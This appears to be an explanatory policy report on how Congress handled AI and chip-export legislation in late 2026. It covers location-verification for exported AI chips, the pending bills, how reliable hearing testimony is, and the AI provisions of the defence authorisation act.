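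Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its internal secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is probably closer still, because cables bend and signing takes time.

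Mainland China and the island of Hainan are both more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in either. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply even with the best connection, and a smuggler could only add to that delay.

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little. If the round trip took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, in Shenzhen, or in the next building on a congested network. The server's location also matters. One in Taiwan would be of little use because mainland China is less than 200 km away across the strait. With several servers, an inspector can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

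The test can fail in other ways. Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip could use a small computer in Singapore to respond in its place while the chip runs in Shanghai. The random number prevents a smuggler from replaying an old response, but it does not help once the key has been extracted. A chip that never connects to the internet won't respond, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. The test also does nothing about remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that is where its owner says it is.

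Alperovitch said his own version would need neither a GPS receiver nor communications equipment inside the chip. He told the committee that location checks were "an investigative tool" and not a kill switch. That modest claim is sensible, because an alert that 500 chips sold to a Malaysian company had stopped responding would give investigators a lead, ideally within days instead of after the next inspection.

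Nvidia already has a tool of this sort, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that reports the condition of its chips to Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia has developed a way to estimate the chips' location from signal delay and other data. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use the tool and face physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, far fewer than smugglers may already have taken to China.

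The tool is also weakest on older chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works on three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It cannot do so on the H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million case. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations for government audits.

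### What do chipmakers object to?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act, the main bill on location checks, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia, which belongs to an industry group that made this argument, has since required many customers to use its own tracking software. It is now difficult to argue that checking a chip's location is impossible, though this doesn't prove the software would stop a determined smuggler.

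Cost is a stronger objection to new hardware than to software. A program that runs on existing servers costs little, and Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free. A new circuit in every chip would be expensive and take years to reach customers, because designers settle a chip's layout long before it goes on sale.

Security is a more serious worry. Any program that reports from inside a data centre gives attackers a target, and a bank or a foreign ministry may not want an American company to receive data from its servers. Nvidia says its program can only read information, not change how the chips operate, and that the chips have no remote off switch. A location check needs only a signed number and a clock, so Congress could limit the requirement to that and forbid collecting anything else.

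The former congressman writing in Townhall worries most about losing foreign customers. He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and says that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. His warning is fair, but satellite buyers had other good suppliers, whereas Feith's figures suggest that Huawei cannot yet supply even China. The warning will matter more if Huawei becomes able to meet that demand.

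Tracking might even help sales. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) states in its findings that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. A Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are should find it easier to get a licence under the November rule.

### The bills in early December 2026

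Feith asked the Senate to pass six bills. Three were close to becoming law by 4 December. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had become the last of the leaders whose approval the bills needed to be included in the final NDAA, which Congress had not yet published or passed.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
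|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips | Cleared for the NDAA |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access | Cleared for the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines, and extend American controls to their firms if talks fail | Cleared for the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the renting of chips | Passed the House |
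| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify and punish foreign firms that copy American models | Passed a House committee |
| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep machines from hostile countries out of subsidised American factories | Not among the bills cleared for the NDAA |

The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to Legis1. A version filed that August with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and required only "feasible and appropriate" technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The version for the NDAA would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion for chips sent abroad, according to Eastland.

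That last choice could determine how much the law achieves. If the Commerce Department accepts a customer's own stock list, or an inspector's count of boxes, the requirement would be easy to meet, and smugglers could get around it with replica servers. If it requires verification from each chip itself, a smuggler would have to break the chip's security. The bill also requires exporters to report credible signs of diversion or tampering, and the department to spend a year studying further safeguards, according to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*. With the reporting duty in place, the government might have learned sooner that Megaspeed had refused to open its boxes.

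The AI Overwatch Act drew more resistance from the White House. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it in January because it would limit the president's discretion over exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 anyway. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. A president can veto such a resolution, so the outright ban is the stronger part of the bill. The White House later added provisions on overseas data centres, but by mid-November Trump had not endorsed any of the three bills (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026).

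Toolmakers won a concession in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped firms such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current one lets them apply for permission. These machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a refusal would reduce China's output before the machines wear out. The bill's effect now depends on how often officials grant permission.

China can also retaliate. Last year the Commerce Department briefly extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to respond, according to Feith. Alperovitch warned that China could gain more such leverage from the older, simpler chips used in cars, appliances and weapons. China aims to make 56% of the world's semiconductors by 2030. Alperovitch wanted tariffs on Chinese chips inside finished products, which would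 give manufacturers a reason to buy chips elsewhere, though consumers would pay part of the cost.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau enforces the rules. The January funding bill would give it $235 million, less than a tenth of what the intermediary in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Feith said the bureau was on course to add fewer names to its blacklist in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. Alperovitch wanted it to make more use of civil fines and bans on exporting, which require less proof than a criminal conviction and would suit careless sellers better than prosecution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify under oath to the Senate Banking Committee in a closed session on 17 December.

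## How reliable is testimony, and does it change law?

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott agreed to let the three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Shortly afterwards, according to Eastland, he opened the hearing at which Jensen Huang testified, so Huang's testimony could not have affected Scott's decision. The senators may have wanted his answers for an investigation, later bills or the television audience, but this case is a reason not to assume that legislators hear testimony before they decide.

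### Who gets invited?

The best evidence on witnesses is *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), which covers the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of them. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, and think tanks and universities 8%. Federal officials dominated the witnesses at the House Armed Services Committee, while business had a larger share at committees such as Energy and Commerce. Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the peak in the late 1970s.

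The chair has the final say over the witness list, but since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Ban and colleagues found that invitations to hearings on legislation followed party interest. Committees invited more federal officials when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and turned more to think tanks, universities and Congress's own experts under divided government.

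The May 2026 House hearing on military AI, where three Pentagon officials were the only witnesses, seems to fit the first pattern. The second may be about to return. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will probably want less advice on legislation from President Trump's officials, though they have promised to summon many of them for investigations.

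To measure how much analysis witnesses offer, Ban and colleagues searched House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for words that tend to go with reasoning and requests for information. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens did. The measure doesn't assess accuracy, so a witness who reasons carefully from a false figure would still score well.

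Their most surprising result concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts inside Congress that a new Republican majority closed in 1995. The committees that had relied most on Congress's own information then invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, relative to the change at other committees, when they might have been expected to replace the office with outside experts. The same majority also cut subcommittees, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. A plausible reason the closure would have this effect is that a committee needs some expertise of its own to know which experts to call and what to ask them.

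Ban and colleagues studied who testified, not what committees did with the advice. They cite earlier research which found that information from hearings affected the content of bills. Their results suggest why this effect is hard to trace. Committees invited more officials and researchers when they had no bill before them, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups once they did. The most analytical advice therefore tends to come before there is a bill to compare it with.

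### What does the House disclosure rule leave out?

The House requires outside witnesses to disclose federal money, foreign-government money, and any posts they hold in organisations with an interest in the hearing. These disclosures are useful when a witness's company sells to the Pentagon.

The rule doesn't cover private American money. A chipmaker, or a foundation that wants chip sales restricted, could pay most of an institute's costs, and the institute's expert could testify on chip exports without naming that funder. The rule doesn't cover a witness's shares either. Serving officials are exempt from the rule because they report their finances under separate ethics laws. Michael's xAI shares came up in May only because Khanna raised them. The rule also doesn't apply in the Senate, where Feith, Mitre and Huang testified.

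A member of Congress with five minutes for questions would benefit from knowing who funds an expert's institute. Such funding does not make the expert wrong, since donors often choose institutes that already agree with them.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Officials testify about their programmes to the legislators who fund them. The administration's 2027 defence request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Michael had told senators that autonomous warfare and computing power were his two big requests, so his account of how fast the Pentagon was adopting AI was also an argument for that funding, which totalled almost $100 billion.

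Companies testify on rules that would bind them. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that American companies should get the best chips first. Senator Jim Banks, who had proposed a law to that effect in 2025, the GAIN AI Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but he told Banks that he didn't recall saying so and did not know the bill's details. Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 is better evidence of what it wanted than Huang's testimony a year later.

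The usual reply is that people with a stake in an issue are often the only ones who know the facts. Only the Pentagon can say how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran its Maven system found. Only Anthropic has the records of the accounts that it says Chinese companies used to copy Claude. A committee that turned such witnesses away would have to rely on outsiders working from press reports.

That is a good reason to invite them, but not to accept what they say without checking it. Members can give more weight to admissions against the witness's own interest, as when Craig Martell said in 2024 that the Pentagon was not doing enough to check whether its models still worked. They can ask for records, as they reasonably could have when Stanley gave Jacobs no error rate for Maven. They can also put someone on the same panel who knows enough to object.

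### The biosecurity hearing that turned to health insurance

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gave an opening statement at the December 2025 hearing on AI and biosecurity. He said he could not "play along with whatever alternate reality exists in this hearing room", and spent most of the rest of the statement on health insurance, vaccines and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. He said he had real concerns about AI and biological weapons, but asked why Republicans would hold a hearing on hypothetical threats and none on a measles outbreak that had reached at least 13 states.

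Clarke similarly complained about expiring insurance subsidies and said Republicans had dismissed 23 Democratic amendments to the committee's oversight plan as unnecessary. On AI policy, she and Pallone mainly criticised a new executive order against states that regulate AI.

They had some excuse, because the majority chooses the subjects of hearings and an opening statement is one of the few places where the minority can raise subjects the majority would rather avoid. Vaccines and public health staff would also matter in an engineered outbreak. But insurance subsidies have very little to do with what an AI model can design, and neither of them discussed the proposals Pannu had submitted in writing.

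The majority's choice of subject was also convenient, since a hearing on future dangers from AI was less awkward for the administration than one on measles. In their book *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues argue that partisanship and close competition for power shape the information legislators collect. This doesn't make Pannu's evidence worse, but it does make the opening statements a poor guide to what the witnesses knew.

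### Who writes the questions?

Outside groups also try to influence what Congress holds hearings about. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former legislators and officials, published *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), a handbook that proposes hearings on all 36 of the commission's recommendations. For each recommendation, it lists a topic, the committees that should meet, the witnesses and the questions.

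For its tenth recommendation, on AI and the life sciences, the commission suggested six committees and six witnesses, including the directors of the White House science office and the National Institutes of Health. All six witnesses held government posts or chaired an official advisory body, and none was an AI developer, DNA manufacturer or independent scientist. In its first suggested question, the commission states that language models have already offered guidance that could help someone plan a biological attack, then asks how to assess the effect, so a member who read it aloud would have told the witness part of the answer. The commission also suggested its own co-chairs as witnesses for a hearing on how Congress should organise its work on biodefense.

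Two of the six committees, House Energy and Commerce and House Science, later held hearings on AI or biotechnology and biosecurity. But they invited quite different people, and the subject was in the news anyway, so the handbook may have had no influence on the hearings.

Such a handbook is not improper, since committee staff are busy and a list of informed questions is better than none. The danger is that groups with the money to prepare hearings will get more of them. Other groups are already making suggestions to the incoming Democratic majority. According to Lau and colleagues, the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, wants hearings with technology executives, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan that includes mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

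### What can nobody check about a closed briefing?

Ban and colleagues' figures for recent years are incomplete partly because Congress may not yet have declassified some hearings. Historians may one day read the transcript of a classified hearing, but if a briefing has no transcript, they can rely only on what people remember or tell a reporter.

Public testimony can be corrected because anyone can, for example, compare Stanley's two figures for how much AI sped up targeting and ask which he meant. People who weren't in the room can't check Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos this way. In the April session on models without safeguards, the presenters concealed the models' names, so no other laboratory could repeat the test and the developers could not respond to it. A member who left alarmed had no way to know whether the method worked on every model or only on a weak one. In closed sessions,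 a company could also tell two committees different things without either finding out.

Closed hearings let a company describe a software flaw before anyone has fixed it, and let an intelligence officer explain how he knows something. The biodefense commission sensibly wanted both open and closed hearings on intelligence about biological threats. Howard Lutnick's closed session with the Senate Banking Committee will at least be under oath, which should discourage him from lying. But an oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Other experts usually catch those, so a committee could hear the secret details in private and still publish the conclusion, how the test behind it worked and who ran it. In most cases, that would give outsiders enough information to challenge the conclusion.

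### Why so much AI law travels in the NDAA

Most bills never get a vote, but the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorises spending, passes every year. An AI provision that would not get a vote of its own can pass as part of it. The fiscal 2026 version was the 65th, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a text, members add amendments, and negotiators merge the two into a final bill. The 2026 text ran to more than 3,000 pages, MeriTalk reported.

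Negotiators also remove provisions at the last stage. In 2025 they left out a plan to override state AI laws, although President Trump supported it. They also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which the White House opposed, after the lobbying campaign led by Nvidia. No one had to defend either decision at a hearing.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions that survived. The main ones appear below, with section numbers from Basumallik and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

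| Subject | Section of the 2026 act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | 1512, 1513 | A Pentagon policy on risks such as data poisoning and jailbreaks, and security rules for AI contractors |
| Theft of models | 6601 | National Security Agency guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states |
| Foreign models | 1532, 6604 | A ban on DeepSeek and similar systems at the Pentagon, with limited waivers, and DeepSeek's removal from intelligence systems |
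| Model testing | 1533 | A common way to assess models by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028 |
| Experiments | 1534 | A task force on isolated computing environments in which staff can try out AI |
| Autonomy | 1061 | Written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 |
| Advanced AI | 1535 | A committee of senior officials, with a report due by 31 January 2027 |

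The 2026 act restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies tied to foreign adversaries. The restriction protects supply chains and genetic data but does not address AI models that design organisms.

Most of these sections require the Pentagon to write a policy but let it decide the content. The one on model testing sets no minimum accuracy for models. It counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users. The January 2028 deadline is also late, given that companies release new models many times a year.

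The security section requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the risks of using it. About three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth's AI strategy declared that "speed wins". Congress will need to ask how much the Pentagon did to compare them.

The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026, but three months later Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed. The act does not require the Pentagon to tell the public. Banks has written to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing, and such requests may do as much good as the section of the act that requires the committee.

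The autonomy provision is modest, but it adds to a series of reporting requirements. The 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief Congress on changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act added yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. With the waiver notices, the defence committees should now learn whenever the Pentagon uses a waiver, the main way around the directive's requirements. Basumallik and colleagues want a further notice when a waiver lasts longer than planned.

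### The 2027 bill in early December

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House and the Senate committee had passed theirs by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). After the election, negotiators still had to settle total defence spending and what to say about Iran, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published a final text, so apart from the chip bills, it is hard to know which AI provisions will survive.

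The House and Senate committees' texts both deal with autonomous weapons. The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and stops each use of force. That would help investigators after a bad strike, but it would not by itself give the person named more time to check a target. The Senate text goes much further, with detailed rules and a firmer minimum standard. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't say whether the Pentagon could still waive its reviews.

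President Trump had moved faster than either. In a memorandum of 5 June, he gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. A law would still matter, because a later president could cancel the memorandum.

A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a framework for putting new models into use quickly, and a pilot project on making biological products close to where troops operate. Amendments before the full committee included a three-year Army trial of automated tools to protect its AI systems, and an assessment of how the Pentagon should replace vulnerable old software as AI makes attacks easier. The incident reports would be the most useful of these measures, since witnesses have given Congress very few figures on how often military AI fails.

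### From a recommendation to a legal text

Similarity between a witness's advice and a later law is not enough to show that the witness changed the law. The advice may have been common in Washington, or staff may have written the provision before the hearing and invited a witness who would support it. Documenting influence requires further evidence, such as a sponsor who also made the recommendation or a committee that says where its text came from.

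| Recommendation | Legal text | Status | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology commission: protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure | Two bills of September 2026 | Introduced | Documented |
| Mitre, March 2025: prepare for far more capable AI | Section 1535 of the 2026 act | Law | Resemblance |
| Tadross and Ferris, March 2025: test models on real military tasks | Section 1533 of the 2026 act | Law | Resemblance |
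| Lohn, May 2022: guard against poisoned data and models | Section 1512 of the 2026 act | Law | Resemblance |
| Michael, May 2026: update Directive 3000.09 | House and Senate versions of the 2027 act | Under negotiation | Resemblance |

The commission's influence on legislation is easy to trace because its own members sponsored the bills. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and introduced the two bills in the Senate with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Two other commissioners, Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, were among the sponsors in the House, according to National Law Review. One bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to write and begin a plan for protecting the industry. Neither bill is law, but the commission has also influenced oversight. In September the Republican leaders of the House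 Science Committee asked three research agencies whether they had carried out its recommendations, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

Mitre's testimony most closely resembles later law. He urged a Senate Armed Services subcommittee to plan for a sudden leap in AI and to work out how such systems could go wrong. Nine months later, Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to do roughly that for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. His testimony could plausibly have influenced the act, since the committee he spoke to helped write it, but other people were giving the same warning.

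The match is looser for Tadross and Ferris, who wanted private tests built around military work, while Section 1533 calls for performance standards and testing procedures in general. Lohn's testimony came more than three years before the legislation, and by 2025 data poisoning was commonly listed among AI risks. Michael's remark may not have been advice, since he was describing work his own department had planned. The president's memorandum followed 17 days later.

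The best-documented influence on the 2026 act came from the executive branch. The House Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the act contains 30 legislative proposals requested by the Trump administration. Agencies send such proposals directly to the committees, so an official who testifies in favour of one may be defending text their own department wrote.

The chip bills suggest that the quality of testimony may have little effect on legislation. Seth Magaziner never found a cybersecurity witness who favoured selling advanced chips to China, yet Nvidia's lobbying kept Banks's bill out of the NDAA in December 2025. A year later, Banks's new bill was one of the three that congressional leaders had cleared. In between, Nvidia's political position had changed but the experts' advice hardly had. Lau and colleagues report that Huang's reinstatement after the Megaspeed scandal added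 momentum to the push for restrictions.
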